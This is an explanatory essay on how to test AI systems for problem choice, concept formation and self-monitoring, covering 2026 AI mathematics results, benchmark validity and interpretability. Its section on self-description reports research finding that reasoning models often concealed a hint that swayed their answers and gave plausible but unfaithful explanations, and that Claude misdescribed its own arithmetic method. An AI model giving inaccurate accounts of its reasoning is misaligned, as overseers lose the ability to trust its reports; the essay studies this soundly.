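In the warehouse test, a person has already decided that sorting parcels is worth learning, and has described each parcel by its depot and its contents. The system only has to find the rule. Many researchers think that general intelligence also includes the work the person did beforehand, along with a sense of when to trust the answer. These are separate operations:

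- **Choosing a problem** starts from a field or a situation and ends with a question that deserves the effort. A system without it may solve everything it is given but, left to itself, spend a month on trivia.
- **Forming a concept** starts from a problem that resists every attempt and ends with a new way of describing it that makes it tractable. A system without it goes on searching within the old description.
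- **Monitoring one's own thinking**, or metacognition, starts from what the system knows and how its reasoning is going, and ends with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. A system without it sounds equally sure whether it knows or guesses.

Herbert Roitblat illustrates concept formation with a puzzle in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). Thirty-two dominoes exactly cover a checkerboard. If someone cuts off two red squares at opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the 62 squares that remain? Trying arrangements one by one would take a person far too long, since the full board has over 12 million. But every domino covers one red square and one black square, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the answer is no. Counting colours also works on larger boards and helps with many other tiling problems.

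A current model can explain this solution, but the explanation is widely available online. Testing whether a system can form a concept requires a problem whose key idea nobody has published.

### Roitblat's argument

Roitblat argues that AI systems depend on people to choose and structure their problems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general intelligence must handle the full range of problems that people handle. Many of these are ill-structured, with no fixed set of moves and no clear test of success.
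2. AI systems have succeeded only at well-structured problems, or at ill-structured ones that people had first simplified.
3. Some problems require an insight that restructures them, and no step-by-step procedure supplies one. Models can repeat insights that people have published, but they cannot solve an insight problem that has no known answer.
4. So current and foreseeable generative models cannot achieve general intelligence.

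Roitblat calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people supply, from the training data to the prompt, and only one that the machine does, which is adjust its parameters. He compares the machine to a runner who drives almost to the end of a marathon and then walks across the finish line.

His best example involves Bongard problems, in which the solver sees six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and must identify the feature. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units. The network then only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with a group. Kharagorgiev had already done most of the problem solving by turning an open-ended problem into a multiple-choice one.

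The demand for breadth in step 1 is reasonable, and AI systems are still weaker at ill-structured work. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

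Step 2 conflates the help people give by designing the learner with the help they give by structuring a particular problem. Most of Roitblat's 17 items concern the learner's design, and humans receive plenty of that kind of help too. Evolution shaped their brains, and schools taught them decimal numerals and algebra, but nobody gives mathematicians less credit because of this. The fairer measure is how much structure people supplied for the problem at hand.

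By that measure, Astra had much less human help than Kharagorgiev's network did. Nobody tells an ARC-AGI-3 player the rules, the relevant objects or the aim, and Astra recorded the games in a compact notation of its own. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody yet knows how robust the capability is. The game designers still supplied a small, closed world with a definite way to win.

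Step 3 makes the most testable claim, and the mathematics of 2026 has refuted it.

### Who posed the problems

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The solver has to determine whether some assignment of values meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

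Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of *n*. According to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), the algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables, so the result matters for theory but not for practice. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

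No published answer existed for the model to repeat. But Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed the problem 27 years earlier, precisely enough that a computer could check a solution. It is less clear whether the algorithm rests on a new concept. The paper's bibliography includes several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system far from the usual study of logic puzzles. This suggests that the model used an existing concept from outside that field, though a citation alone does not prove it.

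The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23, also answer a question that a human, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, posed in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, which takes only a few thousand multiplications for a 20-by-20 table. The new proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but it cannot determine whether any of the ideas are new, so specialists will have to judge that.

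*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved while working with internal Claude models. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so people had posed every one, and a count like this would miss a system that posed an excellent problem of its own.

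OpenAI's release in October followed the same pattern. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and got 372 results, a success rate of 9%. Almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People therefore supplied the problems but gave the model very little help in solving them.

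A well-stated question can already contain a good deal of human thought. The mathematician Dave Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes research as working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, finding out why the guesses are wrong and "carving out the right definitions". Someone who pastes a famous conjecture into a chatbot benefits from years of such work. Some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős were ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of them, had to decide which version was the most sensible (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

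### New concepts or old ones in new places

The best evidence about concepts comes from mathematicians who recognised their own ideas in AI solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions used it on two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. The model did not invent the concept, but it evidently applied it successfully where nobody had tried it, which is a large part of what Roitblat means by insight.

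Other solutions may have gone further. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with these ideas once they understand them. The high proportion of general proofs is also evidence that the model did not mostly search for odd cases. Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples, and a general proof has to cover every case.

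Even so, an idea that completes one proof may be useless elsewhere. The colouring argument counts as a concept because it solves many problems besides the checkerboard. By the same standard, a model has formed a new mathematical concept if other people or systems use its idea on problems it was not designed for, but a few months is too soon to tell whether they will.

So Roitblat was right that people choose nearly all the problems, but models can find insights of their own, which he denied. His conclusion would now have to depend mainly on problem choice and ill-structured work.

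### Judging which research is worth doing

Language models already choose some problems themselves. TheoremDB, a public collection of open problems, offers a prompt for having ChatGPT choose a promising one and attempt it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. Choosing from a list is easier to test than thinking of a question, though it is also an easier task.

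*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research written by a Claude model. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers said they were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals, with one preferred in each. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

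That is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Guessing would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so Fable 5 scored slightly less than two standard deviations above chance.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise the scores of both.

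Expert opinion may also not be the right standard. Baig and colleagues use it because some safety research has no result that anyone can check, at least not soon. But a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Suppose the experts' preferences are right for 80% of pairs, a model is right for 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The model would seem slightly worse than a typical researcher although it was considerably better.

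However, this cannot explain a score as low as 60%. On the same assumptions, a model that agrees with the experts on 60% of pairs is right about only 67% of them, while the experts are right about 80%. Expert labels are therefore good enough to identify poor judgement, but not to measure judgement better than the experts' own.

Other tests use standards that do not depend on asking experts, with problems of their own:

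- *TastyBench* uses how fast a paper collects citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. Models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A brilliant idea that nobody else had would also score badly.
- Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, uses the results of experiments. Each model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task, though the uncertainty runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

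TasteVal has the most convincing standard, but its problems are chosen by people rather than by the models being tested. This matters because designing a study and choosing its question seem to be separate skills. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

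A fairer test of problem choice would combine the two approaches. Testers could take pairs of proposals on which a model and the experts disagree, carry out both, and ask researchers to judge the results without telling them who preferred which proposal. This is more practical now that AI agents can do much of the work cheaply. The test would still favour research that yields useful results quickly.

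### Knowing what one does not know

Choosing a problem well also requires some idea of whether one can solve it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic employee Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, mostly with messages such as "keep going", and it found a new lower bound related to the problem. Claude may have underestimated itself the first time, but the encouragement may also have made no difference, because the second attempt used about 60 copies working together for a day and a half.

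Comparing two models on the same questions gives better evidence. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reported results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. GPT-5-thinking-mini could evidently predict, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong. Ordinary scoring doesn't reward this ability and ranks o4-mini higher, because a wrong answer gets the same score as "I don't know".

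OpenAI's researchers proposed a scoring rule that would reward self-knowledge. The tester announces a confidence threshold *t*, gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, so a system should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A system that cannot estimate its own chances will do badly however much it knows.

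Declining a question does not prove that a system has examined its own state, since it may have learned that questions about obscure people are usually hard. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out such explanations in a 2025 paper, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. Lindsey recorded the internal pattern that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation indicated the concept.

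At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Because Lindsey controlled what was injected, the correct reports are good evidence of some real self-monitoring. The low success rate shows that this self-monitoring was unreliable in a leading model of 2025.

### Why fluent self-description is weak evidence

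Language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their own thinking. A model can therefore write "I'm not certain, so let me check" because people often write such sentences at that point in an explanation, even if nothing inside the model represents uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, also from 2025, measured how far such descriptions can be trusted. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave a plausible argument for the answer without mentioning the hint. Claude's explanations tended to be longer when they left the hint out, so the omissions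 were not made to save space.

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did something, so this failure does not separate machines from humans. But it does mean that a tester should not credit a model with self-monitoring just because it talks about its doubts. The tester needs either to change something inside the system and check whether its report changes too, as Lindsey did, or to make it act on its confidence under the scoring rule with a penalty.

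## What success or failure on a task shows

A correct answer can be as misleading as a fluent description of how the system reached it. Testers often reason roughly as follows:

1. If a system has the operation, it will pass the test.
2. The system passed the test.
3. So it has the operation.

Passing a task does not prove that a system has the ability being tested, because it may have passed in another way. Logicians call the mistake of assuming otherwise affirming the consequent, and Roitblat thinks it undermines the use of benchmarks to measure general intelligence. He gives the example that you can't tell who took some cookies just from the fact that they are missing.

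The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that the system had no other way to pass. For people, this is often a safe assumption. A woman who can multiply any two four-digit numbers in her head must be calculating, because nobody could memorise all 81 million products. A computer could easily store them, so the same performance by a computer could come from calculation or memory.

A success can be strong evidence that a system has a cognitive operation, or almost none, depending on how likely the system would be to succeed by other means. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has the operation, and that a system with it would pass 95% of the time. If a system without it would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system has the operation to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%. If a system without it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises that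 probability to 95%. Roitblat therefore goes too far in calling benchmarks "of no value" for working out what caused a success.

Alternative explanations for a success also have to be realistic. Roitblat suggests that people could label every possible ARC grid with its transformation, so that the model only has to report their labels. But a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours has 10^100 possible patterns, so nobody could label more than a tiny fraction of them. It is much more plausible that the model was trained on millions of similar puzzles.

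### Chess and Deep Blue

Many researchers once expected that a program would need something like general thought to play chess well. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Roitblat recounts that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter still argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. This view was reasonable at the time, because strong human players plan, recognise patterns and learn from their defeats, and no one had shown that a machine could match them without doing the same.

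Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by searching. From the current position, it followed possible sequences of moves and replies, and scored the position at the end of each sequence for features such as material and the safety of the king. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. For example, if one move led to a score of +3 against a weak reply but −2 against the best reply, and another led to +1 against a weak reply and 0 against the best, the program would choose the second move because its worst outcome was better.

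A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, possible sequences of three moves by each side. The special chips in IBM's Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions per second, and the program skipped sequences that could not affect its choice. IBM's engineers, with help from grandmasters, also gave it detailed scoring rules and a library of openings. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½.

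Most of the field concluded from Deep Blue's success that chess does not require general intelligence, rather than that Deep Blue had it. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that one can "bypass deep thinking in playing chess".

Some people accuse critics of moving the goalposts when they decide, after a machine succeeds at a task, that the task never needed intelligence. The accusation is fair if the machine's success is the critics' only reason. They had another reason in the case of Deep Blue, because its engineers knew how it chose its moves, and its method could do nothing except play chess. Nobody understands a large language model in comparable detail, so it is harder to tell whether its successes show intelligence.

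Chess is still a reasonable test of planning in people because they can't examine 100 million positions per second, as some computers can. So its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what testers say it measures, depends on who or what is playing.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Psychologists who studied animals faced the same problem more than a century ago. In Berlin, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems and tap out the answers with a hoof. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught it to calculate, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery.

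The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans usually answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer and the horse could see the questioner, and nearly always failed otherwise. Pfungst discovered that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, then straightened up without realising it when the taps reached the right number. The horse stopped tapping when it saw this movement. Hans was impressively skilled at reading people, but he was not doing arithmetic.

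In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now called Morgan's canon: an observer should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan's dog Tony opened a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog push its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and it took weeks to do this reliably. A passer-by who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

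Morgan's canon is a good defence against wishful thinking, but it is hard to apply to a language model because it isn't clear which process counts as lower. Storing millions of worked puzzles may take far more machinery than learning one general rule. Morgan later added that an observer may accept the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty. Pfungst's experiments are therefore a better guide than the canon alone, because he found conditions in which a horse that could calculate and a horse that read people would behave differently.

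### Correct answers from unintended rules

One way to look for independent evidence is to ask a model for its rule as well as its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-style problems about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They gave three reasoning models from 2025 each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. They then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

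| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one problem, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent digits. This gave the correct answer only by accident, because the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours. In another problem, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

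Because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, the researchers compared each rule with the model's grid. The two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct, so the stated rules are reasonable evidence about how the models reached their answers.

The comparison with people is less reliable. The graders could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of these rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the real gap could well be smaller than the one in the table. People also saw pictures instead of digits, so they had no colour numbers to sort.

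Mitchell's group also tested GPT-5.2 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the digits changed to symbols, so that 3 became @ and 4 became #. The rules stayed the same, but its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Some of its success therefore depended on the familiar digits. It may have used numerical shortcuts, or it may just have had trouble reading the strange symbols. It still solved most of the puzzles, so its performance did not depend mainly on the digits.

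### A colour code missing from the prompt

ARC Prize found evidence in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that the model was already familiar with the ARC test. The prompt contained grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or of which colours the digits stood for. Chollet and colleagues report that the model still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", using the correct ARC colours. They conclude that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

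The public ARC puzzles had been on the internet for years, so Gemini could have known the colour code without having memorised the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes a subtler way training can weaken the test. A developer has a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats this for millions of puzzles. Most hidden puzzles will then resemble something the model has practised, so it has much less to work out. ARC Prize thinks this has happened, intentionally or not, but cannot measure how much it has raised the scores.

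Such training might also teach a model a general operation. Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words by practising on 100,000 artificial languages, and it could then do so in languages it had never seen. Practice counts as a shortcut only to the extent that the resulting skill fails on puzzles unlike those in training.

Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence of such a failure. The reasoning models they tested averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC problems, which have been public since 2023, and 31.2% on new problems about the same concepts. Contamination, meaning test material in the training data, could explain part of this difference, but the new problems may also be harder, partly because those about counting show the totals in an unusual way.

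### The same rule used in five ways

Models from early 2026 still produced many correct grids without reliable command of the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave models the usual examples for each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and then asked them to use the rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
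- create a new example
- repair a faulty example with limited changes
- start from a finished grid and work out what the original could have been.

On the standard task, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the puzzles. GPT-5.4 succeeded at all five other uses on only about 47% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 58%, and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 38%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that succeeded at each use 85% of the time, independently, would succeed at all five only 0.85⁵ = 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not measure how often people who solve a puzzle would also pass all five parts. Two other models ranked differently on the two measures. MiniMax M2.5 did better than Kimi K2.5 on the standard task (72.9% to 63.4%), but Kimi succeeded at all five uses almost twice as often (38.6% to 20.6%). A tester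 who looked only at the standard score would have wrongly judged MiniMax the better learner of rules.

Models also sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule in another part of the test. Beger and colleagues call this a "Potemkin-like failure mode", after work by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, who tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Beger and colleagues report that a model's wrong answers agreed with its own correct program only 21% of the time. That percentage means little, because an answer that breaks a rule will almost always disagree with a program that follows it. The cases themselves are still informative, although they may be careless mistakes, since most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

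On 50 new puzzles the researchers made, no model succeeded at all five uses more than 8% of the time. The experiment did not include Astra or GPT-6.2. They would probably do better, because they score much higher on ARC-AGI-2, but those scores come from the standard task, which does not measure how flexibly a model can use a rule.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which can't be predicted from the ellipses.

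In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these a neural network learns. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law of gravitation, it should have needed only a few examples.

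The model's predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law these predictions implied. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the sine of the distance plus 8,569.2, and on another term. A simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample, so the data contained enough information to recover it.

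*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. After training, the network still had only a rough map of space, and calculating 1/r² accurately requires an accurate value for the distance r.

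Liu and colleagues trained simpler networks on ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each one could use. They then tried to read various quantities from the networks' internal activity, with 1 meaning a perfect reading:

| Past positions available | Dimensions of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network given a long history of positions seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the network given only two positions seems to have calculated forces, as Newton's theory requires. The first network made better long-range predictions because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. A tester who ranked the networks by accuracy would therefore have ranked the first one higher, even though the second represented Newton's force more precisely.

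### Failures that mislead

Inferring from a failure that an operation is missing is a different kind of mistake. The inference is valid, but its premise that any system with the operation would pass is often false. A system can have the operation and still fail because it misreads the input, misunderstands the request, loses track of its work or answers in the wrong format.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says. People make grammatical mistakes when they are tired or distracted without losing their knowledge of grammar. An AI system's performance can similarly understate what it is able to do.

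It did so when Mitchell's group showed the ConceptARC problems to the three models as images:

| Model | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Gemini found the intended rule about four times as often as it drew the correct grid. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. o3's score rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could write programs to analyse the image. Its weights were the same, so the lower score partly measured how well it could read the image.

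Suppose a system that has the operation would still fail a task 80% of the time because it misreads images, and a system without it would fail 95% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the system has the operation only from 50% to about 46%. A faulty harness can make a failure equally uninformative, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

Vafa and colleagues' small test of large language models illustrates how an unclear request can make failure hard to interpret. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. All three models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation on request, so the failure does not show that they lacked it. They may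 not have recognised that it applied, or they may have made mistakes while doing hundreds of calculations.

Failure is harder to interpret when a system has seen too few examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each of their puzzles, and it got all ten test grids right on only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58.3%. The network could evidently apply many of the rules, so the first result is weak evidence about that ability. It does show that the network was bad at inferring a rule from three examples, which matters if the test is meant to measure abstraction.

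### Looking inside the model

When several explanations fit a model's behaviour, researchers can look for the operation inside the model. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity represents and how it produces the output.

In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without using the method children learn at school. One set of internal features estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

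When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from texts that teach arithmetic, while it developed its actual method during training. The answer was correct and the explanation was a valid way to add, but neither showed how Claude had done the sum.

Claude's unusual method still counts as an operation if it works for many inputs and can serve different tasks. The researchers found that some of the features for adding last digits were also active in quite different texts, such as one where the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. This is better evidence of a reusable operation than a list of correct sums. They also changed some of these features and observed the effect on the answer, which is evidence that the model was using them.

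Many interpretability results lack this last step. Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force from a network's activity almost perfectly, but a quantity can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. The patterns that Mondorf and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-27B may also have no effect on its answers. They repeatedly compared the internal pattern for one puzzle with the patterns for two others, only one of which required the same kind of change, such as moving or recolouring objects. The matching puzzle had the more similar pattern 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was still 71.6% for puzzles that looked alike, so superficial resemblance does not explain the result.

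Anthropic's interpretability methods also captured only part of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts. Such methods can confirm that a model uses a particular operation in a particular case, but failing to find an operation is weak evidence that it is absent.

### Whether the route matters

Some researchers infer how a system works internally from how closely its behaviour matches people's. Centaur, a language model, was trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call this kind of inference the "ascription fallacy". In one of the experiments, other language models given only information about the task predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This shows that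 a close match does not require Centaur's special training, but it does not show that the models work differently from people.

A machine can have general intelligence without thinking as people do, so one could argue that its method does not matter at all if its performance is broad and reliable. People trust calculators that use binary numbers, and even Roitblat accepts that the method is unimportant if we only want a computer to play chess or find cancer in X-rays. Broad success is also evidence against shortcuts, since a system would need a great many of them to succeed at thousands of unrelated tasks.

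This argument is right about a system that succeeds in every case. If an operation is a transformation of inputs into outputs, a system that always produced the right output would have the operation, whatever happened inside it. But testers see only a sample of cases, and internal processes that give the same outputs on that sample may give different outputs on other cases. Knowing which process a system uses therefore helps to predict what it will do next.

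Vafa and colleagues found direct evidence in the board game Othello that networks with similar scores on one task can differ in what they have learned. They trained five types of network to predict moves, and each type's top choice was legal at least 99% of the time. They also measured how far each network's generalisations depended on the position on the board, which determines the legal moves. Some networks apparently tracked only enough of the position to choose a legal move. When the networks were retrained to answer new questions about the board, those that depended more closely on the position generally did better, though the comparison involves few networks and the relationship was much stronger for some questions than for others. For example, the weakest type was right 79% of the time about which colour had more pieces and the strongest 97%, although their legal-move scores were almost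 the same.

Claude's method of addition also suggests that it could get the middle digits of long sums wrong. For 4,827 + 3,594, an estimate of roughly 8,400 and a final digit of 1 are not enough to determine the answer, because 8,391, 8,401, 8,411 and 8,421 all fit. To get long sums right, the model needs a more precise estimate or some way of handling the middle digits. A tester who had seen only a perfect score on two-digit sums would have no reason to look for errors in longer ones.

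## How to choose tasks that exercise an operation

Longer sums would show whether Claude can handle the middle digits, but a tester will think to try them only after considering how else a system could get short sums right. Benchmark designers often neglect this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it, and only 16% compared scores using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

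More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle larger ones.

### A procedure for designing a test

A tester can avoid many of these problems in five steps:

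1. State the operation, including its input, output, conditions of use and characteristic failure.
2. List the other ways in which a system could pass, and the other reasons why it could fail.
3. Design tasks on which the other ways of passing give wrong answers.
4. Vary one demand at a time and keep everything else the same.
5. Give people the same tasks under the same conditions.

Suppose the operation is tracking, which means working out an object's new position from its current position and a change. A system without it may correctly describe what each change does but get the object's position wrong after a few changes. To test for tracking, a tester can put a ball in one of five boxes, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and give twelve commands. The command "zup", for example, moves the ball two boxes to the right, wrapping around from box 5 to box 1. The system has to say which box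 the ball ends up in.

If the only other command moves the ball one box to the left, a system can pass without tracking the ball, by counting how often each command occurs and working out the total shift. The tester can block this by replacing the second command with "mip", which moves the ball to the mirror-image box (from 1 to 5, from 2 to 4, and the reverse, while a ball in 3 stays there). The order of the commands now matters. From box 1, "zup mip" takes the ball to box 3, while "mip zup" takes it to box 2. A system that only counts commands will give the same answer to both.

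The invented words make it harder to pass by remembering a published puzzle. Each box should be the correct answer equally often, so that always choosing the same one succeeds only 20% of the time. The tester also has to decide whether the system may write and run code. If it may, a correct answer could show that the system can write a program to track the ball rather than track the ball itself.

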